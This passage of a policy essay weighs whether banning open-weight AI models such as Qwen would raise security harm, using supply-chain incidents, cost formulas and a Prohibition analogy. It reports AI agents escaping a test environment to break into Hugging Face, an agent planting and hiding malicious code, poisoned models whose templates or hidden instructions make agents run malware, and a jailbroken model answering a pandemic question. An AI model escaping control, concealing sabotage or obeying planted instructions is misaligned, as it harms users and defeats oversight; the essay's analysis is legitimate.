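The closest thing to a measurement of s, the share of users who keep the banned software, comes from the Kaspersky ban. In *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott counted the organisations whose computers contacted Kaspersky's update servers. By November 30, 2024, two months after the ban on updates took effect, 58% of the US organisations they had seen earlier that year had stopped, which puts s at 42%. With a risk ratio of 5, total harm would roughly double.

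This estimate has several weaknesses. Some of the connections may have come from security researchers, and a copy that had stopped checking for updates wouldn't appear in the data. Two months is also a short time for a large organisation to replace software. The ban may not have caused the whole decline, since use fell by 69% in Germany, where the government had only issued a warning.

More people might keep a banned model than kept Kaspersky's antivirus program. Unlike antivirus software, a model that summarises documents this year will do it just as well next year without updates. Kaspersky also replaced its program remotely, which a model's publisher can't do.

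Many developers who use open models already have a closed alternative. In a survey of developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models, and 50% used both open and closed ones. The 29% who used only open models made up 37% of all open-model users. At a ratio of 5, total harm would rise if exactly that group carried on after a ban. The share who carried on could be smaller, because a ban on Chinese models would leave them other open models to switch to, or larger, because some developers with a closed alternative would still prefer to keep the models they have.

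No comparable figure exists for pᵤ or L, so any value for either is a guess. L is especially hard to average because a few victims lose far more than the rest. *Cloud Threat Highlights*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz, mentions criminals who asked more than $50,000 for access to GitHub's internal code. Most people whose passwords leak lose much less. L doesn't affect the break-even point if it stays the same after a ban, but it could rise if people who keep a model illegally don't ask for help.

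### Official channels fail too

A fair value for pₒ has to account for attacks that arrive through the official channel. In 2024, attackers got into the automated release system of Ultralytics, the project behind widely used YOLO models, and then into the project's account on PyPI, the official registry of Python packages. PyPI removed four malicious versions. The clinic that counts cells with YOLO could have installed one of them while following security advice.

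In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they used a stolen access token, and the malicious versions collected passwords and keys as soon as someone installed them. Users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes later.

The incident gives a rough idea of one part of pₒ. LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week, so about one in 7,000 to 9,000 of a year's installs was malicious, if there was no other such attack that year. The risk to a particular user depends on how often they update. A system that installs the newest version once a day at a random time would have had about an 11% chance of installing it during those two and a half hours, and one that does so once a month would have had about a 0.3% chance. A frozen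 copy would have had no risk from this attack, which counts in favour of unofficial copies that nobody updates.

Users can avoid most such attacks by waiting before they install new versions, because other people find the malware in the meantime. PyPI suggests waiting about three days, except for urgent security fixes. It received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. On a site without staff or a reporting system, a malicious file could still be available after three months.

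Attackers can also compromise frameworks. In April, they uploaded a malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, a framework built on PyTorch, that stole credentials from developers who imported it (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*). The maintainers removed it at the end of the month.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI didn't contact Hugging Face until July 20, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems.

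Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and its own packages were clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the agents couldn't have published one. If they had replaced a popular model, its users would have downloaded the replacement from the right page under the right name, and only people who had saved a hash of the original could have noticed.

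An average can obscure the risk of a rare but large failure. Suppose a hub with 18 million users has a 1% chance each year of a failure that compromises a tenth of them. That adds only 0.1 percentage points to pₒ, but the failure would compromise 1.8 million people. Unofficial sources are scattered, so one break-in is unlikely to reach so many people.

Strangers can also upload malicious files to a hub without breaking into anything. In November 2026, the security research group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two of them were GGUF models with a Windows program attached after the weights. The attackers could not make the GGUF file start the program, so they altered the template that formats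 each conversation. The model then began every reply with a command that would unpack and run the program if the user entered it.

黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had removed all five models by November 29, two days after malspark's announcement. The scan suggests that such files are very rare on the hub, though it probably missed other kinds of attack. These models came from unknown accounts, so they provide little evidence about the risk of downloading Qwen from Alibaba.

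If pₒ is higher than people assume, the ratio pᵤ/pₒ is lower, and a ban adds less harm. But many attacks on official channels ended within hours or days because somebody reported the files to people with the authority to remove them.

### Harm to other people

L covers only the user's own losses. Let E be the average harm that each compromise does to other people. The change in yearly harm is then

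N·(L + E)·(s·pᵤ − pₒ).

A larger E magnifies any rise or fall in harm but doesn't change the break-even point, provided that a compromise does as much harm to others after the ban as before. It might do more after the ban, because an intruder may be able to use a server for months if nobody patches or watches it.

Stolen credentials are the best-documented way that harm spreads. When attackers break into the travel company's server, they may find keys to its booking system and its customers' passport details. Wiz reports that access tokens stolen in May 2026 were used weeks later in other break-ins, apparently by different groups. Another gang got into an AI development platform through one account and took thousands of secrets, including the platform's customers' credentials.

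A small compromise can affect many people. Malicious packages on public registries infected two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, according to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI replaced the certificates, and everyone with one of its Mac apps had to update by June 12, 2026.

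Some attacks use each victim's credentials to reach the next. If each compromise leads to R others on average, the total for each initial compromise is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. An R of 0.2 makes the total 25% larger, and an R of 0.8 makes it five times as large. Nobody has measured R for AI software, so E is as much a guess as L.

When attackers hijack graphics processors, the owner mostly loses money. Wiz found cryptocurrency miners on model-serving systems at several cloud providers, and one miner displayed a fake training message to look like ordinary work. But an attacker can also use a hijacked server to attack other people. Uren expects open-weight models to become capable of attacks like the Hugging Face break-in before long. An intruder could then run one on the victim's processors, and the attacks would appear to come from the victim.

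AI agents can make a compromise worse because they already have access to files and accounts. Three of the models malspark found targeted people who let a coding agent run commands. Whenever the user typed "What is", hidden instructions told the agent to download and run a script. The user didn't have to copy a command, and an agent with a company's passwords could have leaked them before anyone looked at the screen.

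### Who would bear it

The formula uses one value of s for everybody, but three groups of users would respond very differently to a ban.

People who deliberately break the law know they have lost their official source. They can save hashes, refuse pickle files and keep the model offline, so their risk may be much closer to pₒ than a ratio of 5 implies. Careless users in this group would face a higher risk, and those who fear prosecution may not warn the people whose data they lose.

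Some users wouldn't know that the ban affected them. Among organisations that run models on their own systems, 68% get at least some of them inside software from other companies, and 18% get them only that way, according to a cloud security report posted on ccinfo.nl. These organisations might never learn that a product they use contains Qwen. Umbelino and Olcott still saw 19 US government agencies contacting Kaspersky's servers after the Kaspersky ban, and it seems unlikely that all of them had decided to ignore it.

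Unaware users can push total harm past the break-even point. Suppose 18% of users don't know they have the model and all of them keep using it, while only 10% of the rest continue. Then s is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.10, or 26%, and at a ratio of 5 total harm rises by about 31%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the company that built the model into its product could remove it in an ordinary update. An AI bill of materials would help more with unaware users than anywhere else.

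Lawful users of general frameworks, such as a hospital that uses PyTorch to read scans, would lose security patches only if the ban covered maintenance. They can't easily stop using these frameworks, so nearly all would continue. If 90% did, total harm would rise if the unpatched framework were more than about 1.1 times as risky as the maintained one.

This group is also likely to be the largest. Wiz found LiteLLM in over a third of the cloud systems it monitors, and people use LiteLLM to reach closed models as well as open ones. A ban on maintaining AI tools could therefore leave a company that has only paid for a closed model running unpatched software. Its customers would share the risk, though they did not choose the software.

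## Whether the harm weakens the safety case for a ban

A government can admit that a ban would leave some people easier to attack and still believe that it makes the world safer. To show that security decay is a good objection to such a ban, a critic needs six premises:

1. After the ban, many people keep using the software.
2. Their copies become more dangerous than official copies would have been.
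3. The added danger to people who continue outweighs the danger that people who stop have escaped.
4. This harm counts against the ban, even when the victims are breaking the law.
5. The harm is large enough, compared with the safety the ban provides, to matter.
6. Legislators can't remove the harm cheaply while keeping the ban.

Premise 1 is probably true, since about 42% of the American organisations in the Kaspersky data were still contacting its servers two months after updates ended. But users might lose their official source even without an American ban. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on AI models that meet certain thresholds, such as two trillion or more parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If Beijing refused to let Moonshot publish models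 of that size abroad, an American ban would be responsible only for any harm it added.

Premise 2 is strong for a ban on maintenance but weak for a ban on hosting, because people can then keep their original files and go on patching vLLM. Premise 3 holds if the share of users who continue, multiplied by the factor by which their risk rises, is more than one. Nobody has measured either number for AI models. The critic can therefore point to a harm that is likely under some bans, but its size is very uncertain. How much it weakens the safety case depends on what the ban is for.

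### Preventing loss of control

Some people want a ban because they fear that a very capable AI could escape human control and kill everyone. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is mainly a response to this fear. It notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%.

Stolen passwords and human extinction are harms of very different kinds, so comparing them requires a common unit. Economists use money. Let D be the extra harm from security decay each year, T the number of years it lasts, P the number of people at risk from the catastrophe, and V the value of one life. The ban prevents more harm than the decay causes if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

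Δp = D·T / (P·V).

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values a life at about $10 million, the figure American policymakers use. At that value, the lives of the roughly 340 million people in the United States are worth $3,400 trillion. Suppose that decay costs $10 billion a year for ten years, from a million extra compromises a year at $10,000 each. Counting only American lives, a ban would break even if it cut existential risk by $100 billion divided by $3,400 trillion, so Δp is about one in 34,000. A ban that cut the risk from 10% to 9.99%, or by one in 10,000, would achieve more than three times the reduction needed.

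Decay would also be a small part of the cost of a halt. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. Its baseline estimate is up to 0.28%, if the whole risk comes at once. A halt would give up that growth, so by this estimate it would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.28 percentage points to be worthwhile. The decay in the example raises that threshold by 0.003 points. The two figures come from different methods, but decay would have to cost about $1 trillion a year to matter as much as the lost growth.

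However, such sums depend heavily on the value placed on a life. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticises a similar calculation by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000 based on what people pay to avoid very small risks. With that value, Δp in the example rises from 0.003% to about 0.6%. The size of the gap between the two kinds of harm is therefore uncertain, but someone who believes the risk is 10% would still find that a ban needs to remove only a small part of it.

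The formula also assumes that the ban works. MIRI's team thinks that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A ban on sharing models that already exist might barely reduce the risk of extinction, because the danger comes mainly from more capable ones.

It is better to weigh each part of the law separately. MIRI's draft would preserve access to current AI, and nearly all its risk reduction would come from stopping large training runs and some research. A rule against fixing vLLM's security flaws would add little to that reduction but cause most of the security decay. A supporter of a halt can accept the enormous value of preventing extinction and still see no reason for that rule.

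### How decay could feed the danger

Insecure copies could also make loss of control more likely. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². To enforce this, it would require large groups of AI chips to be kept in monitored facilities, but owners could keep up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips elsewhere.

An attacker who hijacked 100 unpatched servers with 16 H100s each would control 1,600 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 40% of that, the chips would together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days, outside any monitored facility. Buying them would cost about $50 million at the treaty team's price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. In practice, training across a hundred sites over the ordinary internet would be much slower, and some owners would notice their servers malfunctioning.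 Hijacking is probably a harder way to break the treaty than smuggling chips, but patches would make it harder still.

An escaped AI might use insecure servers too, since it would need somewhere to run. AI agents have already broken into Hugging Face. MacCarthy cites a UK AI Security Institute report about an agent that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to put malicious code into an open source project and then hide what it had done. A fork maintained by a few overworked volunteers might be an easier target than a project with a security team.

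A ban could also reduce what governments know about who runs which software. MIRI's draft relies partly on mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers to find chips. A company that faces punishment for keeping an old copy of Qwen has a reason to hide the machine it runs on. If the company is allowed to keep the copy, it can register the machine. Supporters of a halt therefore have their own reasons to want the remaining software patched and its users known to governments.

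### Preventing misuse

If a ban is meant to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks, its costs and benefits are of the same kind. Let A be the yearly harm from attacks that use the banned models, q the share of that harm the ban prevents, and F the yearly loss to defenders who can no longer use the models. With D as before, the ban reduces total harm if

q·A > D + F.

In the earlier example, half of 100,000 users continue and yearly losses rise by $15 million. If defenders lose another $5 million and attacks with the banned models cost $100 million, the ban has to prevent more than 20% of those attacks to reduce total losses. All these values are invented, but the example shows why q matters so much. Attackers who already have the weights are among the people least likely to delete them.

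MacCarthy replies that people make the same complaint about gun control, and that gun bans have greatly improved public safety anyway. His comparison works better for future models than for existing ones, because a gun is hard to copy, but one person with a weights file can supply thousands of others.

Uren reports an AI Security Institute finding that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A ban on one released model would therefore protect people only briefly unless it also covered the model's successors. Security decay could even keep an old model useful to criminals, because a model from 2026 may be good at exploiting flaws that were common that year, and servers not updated since then would still have them.

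The comparison changes if the misuse could kill very large numbers of people. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered. The instructions might not work, but if a model could really help someone start a pandemic, A would be so large that even a small q would outweigh the decay.

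### The loss to defenders

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events when it investigated the break-in by AI agents. In a statement Uren quotes, the company said it finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it didn't have to send attackers' commands or stolen credentials to another company.

Closed models can replace some of this. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given leading security firms access to advanced models for finding flaws in open source projects. A small company probably wouldn't get such access, and even a paying customer can suddenly lose a hosted model, whereas nobody can switch off a copy on a defender's own computer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could offer two of its models to foreigners. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check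 every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers.

A supporter of a ban could answer that one investigation is a small sample, and that closed companies can loosen their safeguards for verified defenders. Loosening them would lower F, but only if the companies did it before the ban took effect. In an Atlantic Council article, Schnapper-Casteras suggests avoiding the loss altogether by punishing misuse of models instead of banning them. This is a serious alternative for cybercrime, but punishment would come too late if someone used a model to cause a pandemic.

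### Keeping out a hostile supplier

A ban on Chinese models is meant to protect users from backdoors and other hidden dangers. The security-decay objection is strongest against this safety rationale, because unofficial copies can contain the same dangers.

Suppose there is a chance h that Alibaba has put a backdoor in Qwen, and a chance t that somebody else has tampered with an unofficial copy. A user of an official copy has a chance h of running a backdoored model. A user of an unofficial copy has a chance of h + (1 − h)t, because a stranger's copy still contains whatever Alibaba put there. If a share s of users continue, all with unofficial copies, the expected number of people with a backdoored model rises when

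s > h / (h + (1 − h)t).

If h is 1% and t is 5%, a ban raises the number once more than 17% of users continue. If h is 20%, more than 83% would have to continue. The objection is therefore strong when a legislator bans Qwen as a precaution, but weak when there is good evidence that Alibaba is dangerous. It is also weaker if most people keep the copies they have. If only one in ten continuing users gets a new copy, the 17% threshold rises to about 67%.

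These numbers may underestimate the danger from unknown uploaders. The ban would close off Alibaba's official files, where the company has a strong reason not to plant a backdoor because it would lose customers around the world if someone found one. A spy who uploads an "improved Qwen" under an invented name has no reputation to lose, and could work for the same government that legislators were worried about.

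The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek is much less open to this objection. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, its reasons include DeepSeek's storage of users' data on servers in China. An unofficial copy of a model running on an agency's own machine wouldn't bring that danger back, because it wouldn't store data on those servers. The department also said that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws. However, International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app.

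Agencies also have staff who can find and remove the software, and few civil servants would download a replacement from a file-sharing network. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies should monitor their network traffic until they have removed everything, and can ask for an exception if the order affects a critical function. A ban that covered every home and small business would lack the staff and probably the monitoring too.

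### Deterrence through danger

MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but he favours a narrower ban, partly because ordinary firms would avoid the models it drove underground.

His argument is strong for companies with something to lose. The travel company has customers, an insurer and perhaps a lawyer, none of whom would want it to run a server that nobody can legally patch. The prospect of a break-in may be enough to make the company stop using the software, even if no one has been harmed. That pressure would grow as more flaws became known. If 90% of users stopped, total harm could fall even if each remaining copy were five times as dangerous.

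Some software companies have used the same kind of pressure against piracy by giving patches only to paying customers, so that hackers hurt pirates more and the legal version becomes more attractive (Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani, 2006). *Let the Pirates Patch?*, an economic model of this choice, finds that withholding patches can be best for society when enforcement against piracy is strong, but that letting everybody patch can be better when enforcement is weak. This makes sense for a ban as well, since weak enforcement leaves more unpatched machines from which attackers can reach other people.

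Withholding patches can also backfire. In the model in *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*, a vendor may raise its price because its legal version has become more attractive, and more people may then use pirated copies than if patches were free for all. Similarly, a ban on open models could lead closed AI companies to raise their prices once the free competition had gone, and some small firms would then keep their old copies because they couldn't afford to switch.

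Doubling the danger to each user reduces total harm only if it makes more than half of the remaining users stop using the software. People who don't know they have it won't stop. Others will underestimate the danger because they can't see it, as many drinkers did in the 1920s.

### Poisoned alcohol under Prohibition

Industrial alcohol is drinking alcohol that has been denatured, or mixed with other chemicals to make it undrinkable. In 1906, the US government began requiring manufacturers to denature their alcohol if they wanted to avoid the liquor tax. When Prohibition made selling alcoholic drinks illegal in 1920, bootleggers stole industrial alcohol and hired chemists to remove the added chemicals. In a 2010 Slate article, Deborah Blum gives a Treasury estimate that thieves were taking 60 million gallons a year by the mid-1920s.

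In 1926, the government decided to make the alcohol harder to clean and more poisonous. One new formula contained four parts methanol (wood alcohol) to 100 parts drinking alcohol, along with benzene and other chemicals. *The History of Poisoned Alcohol Includes an Unlikely Culprit* (Rothman, 2015) reports that Time magazine warned that three ordinary drinks might cause blindness. Later formulas contained up to 10% methanol.

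Blum reports that poisoned alcohol killed 400 people in New York City in 1926 and 700 the next year, and that by some estimates the government's programme had killed at least 10,000 people by 1933. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) traces the 10,000 figure to Blum and notes that she didn't give its source. It also quotes a count of 750 deaths for New York in 1926. Some people would have died without the new formulas, since bad liquor was already killing New Yorkers in 1922. How many more deaths the stronger poison caused is unknown.

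Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, argued that the government had no duty to supply drinkable alcohol when the Constitution forbade it. He called a person who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide". The League also argued that legal alcohol had killed far more people than the poison would kill while the country gave up drinking. This claim about total harm could have been right if enough people had stopped.

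New York's chief medical examiner, Charles Norris, said that the government knew it wasn't stopping people from drinking and was therefore morally responsible for the deaths. Senator Edward Edwards of New Jersey called the policy "legalized murder". New York's deaths rose in the first year after the change, which slightly supports Norris because it shows that many people kept drinking, but it doesn't show how many were frightened into stopping.

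The poison was a poor deterrent partly because drinkers couldn't recognise it. The Prohibition unit's chief chemist said that Americans would notice the taste of denatured alcohol, yet in 1923 he had admitted that only a skilled chemist with a good laboratory could detect methanol. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019), the League even lobbied to remove the word "poison" from the containers, which made no sense if the purpose was to frighten people. A user who opens a tampered Qwen file would also struggle to notice the danger, because the model answers questions normally.

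The harm was also unequal. Ravenna (2025) writes in *Americans knew their booze was poisoned* that wealthier people could get medicinal whiskey or drink on cruises abroad, while poorer people drank whatever they could find. After a ban on AI software, a bank could pay programmers to patch its private copy, but a language school couldn't afford to.

People who evade a rule can also create a new danger, as another case from the same period shows. The government required makers of Jamaica ginger, a medicine that was mostly alcohol, to add enough bitter ginger extract to discourage drinking. Some makers substituted an industrial chemical that looked like the extract and turned out to damage nerves. Ravenna gives estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 people affected, many of them paralysed. Like the buyers of a fork with untested changes, the drinkers couldn't tell that the product was different.

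### How far the comparison goes

No legislator proposes to put flaws into vLLM, and a stolen password is usually less serious than blindness. Under a hosting ban, the government only stops certain companies from distributing a file. If a stranger then adds a backdoor, the stranger deserves most of the blame. Zach Jensen of the Mob Museum, whom Ravenna interviewed, similarly puts most of the blame for the poisonings on the bootleggers, who sold the alcohol as safe.

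A ban on maintenance is worse, because volunteers are willing to fix the flaws and the law would stop them. During Prohibition, Norris's office tested confiscated whiskey and warned the public about what it found. A law against publishing patches and advisories would be a little like a law against those tests and warnings. The government wouldn't have created the software's flaws, but it would be keeping people from protecting themselves against them.

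Intentions also matter. Snopes found no good evidence that officials set out to kill drinkers, and Blum herself describes the deaths as accepted collateral damage. Officials who accept that a ban will make some copies less secure are in a similar position. Withholding patches so that break-ins will frighten others is harder to defend, because it uses the victims as a warning. MacCarthy doesn't propose this, and a ban could make a model unattractive simply by making it illegal and hard to find.

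### Whether harm to people who break the law counts

A supporter of a ban could argue that harm to people who knowingly keep banned software doesn't weaken the case for the ban, because they were warned and could have stopped. Few people would object to a law against burglary, for example, because burglars sometimes injure themselves. Wheeler took much the same view of drinkers.

The comparison with burglary is weak for someone who uses an old model to summarise documents and harms nobody. It also fits poorly with a ban on a hostile supplier's models. That ban is meant to protect users, so its supporters can't easily say that harm to users doesn't matter. Supporters of a ban meant to prevent extinction have a better case for giving the harm less weight, since people who keep dangerous software may be putting everyone else at risk. Even then, a court would normally fit the punishment to the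 offence, whereas an attacker may take a careless student's savings and leave a professional criminal alone.

Dividing up an example from the discussion of unaware users shows how much the answer matters. Of 100,000 users, 18% keep the software without knowing they have it, and 10% of the rest keep it knowingly. The yearly chance of a compromise is 1% before the ban. After it, the chance is 5% for those who keep the software and zero for those who stop using it.

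| Group | People | Compromises a year before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who stop | 73,800 | 738 | 0 | −738 |
| Unaware users | 18,000 | 180 | 900 | +720 |
| People who break the law knowingly | 8,200 | 82 | 410 | +328 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,310 | +310 |

In this example, the ban causes a net increase of 310 compromises a year if harm to people who knowingly break the law counts fully, and a net decrease of 18 if it doesn't count at all. The net effect is zero when their harm gets about 5% of the normal weight, so the ban reduces harm overall only if theirs is almost completely ignored.

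Now suppose the law also stops patches for 10,000 lawful users, such as hospitals that can't replace PyTorch, and their risk rises from 1% to 5% as well. That adds 400 compromises, which makes the total worse whatever anyone thinks about lawbreakers. A critic of a maintenance ban can therefore accept Wheeler's whole argument and still have a good objection, because the hospitals and their patients haven't broken any law.

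### Whether a maintenance exception answers the objection

The harm can be read as a reason to add a maintenance exception to the ban, not to drop the ban. The best evidence for this reading is that the largest and least deserved harm comes from stopping patches for software that lawful users also rely on, and an exception would prevent most of it. If the ban is meant to prevent loss of control, allowing a patch that checks the length of a block of weights would barely reduce the ban's benefit, and might add to it by making servers harder to hijack. The router ban shows that a regulator with strong security reasons can make such an exception on the first day.

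The objection can also be read as counting against the ban itself, because a realistic exception would leave much of the harm in place. Legislators may omit the exception, as they did in the TikTok law, and frightened companies and volunteers may stop more than the law requires. For example, Anthropic's customers in the United States lost two models because of a rule about foreigners. People with illegal copies may also be afraid to ask for a patch.

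Patches and published hashes also do little for people who want a newer or adapted version of a model. The obvious remedy for them is a trusted site that checks each version and takes responsibility for it, but a hosting ban removes such sites. Making an exception for one would nearly repeal the ban.

Each reading is therefore right about a different kind of ban. An exception would remove most of the harm from a ban on maintenance but little of the harm from a ban on hosting. The harm from a hosting ban is probably smaller, but it is inherent in the ban.

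Legislators who distrust Alibaba face a problem that they can't solve by changing the wording of a ban. An American site allowed to host and check Qwen might distribute a backdoor that its tests can't find, but without such a site, some users will get Qwen from people who deserve even less trust. Legislators can reduce the number of those users by making sure there is a good alternative. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the emerging American response includes efforts to strengthen the country's own open-weight models. A travel company that can download a free American model of similar quality, with patches and a known publisher, has little reason to look for Qwen on a file-sharing network.
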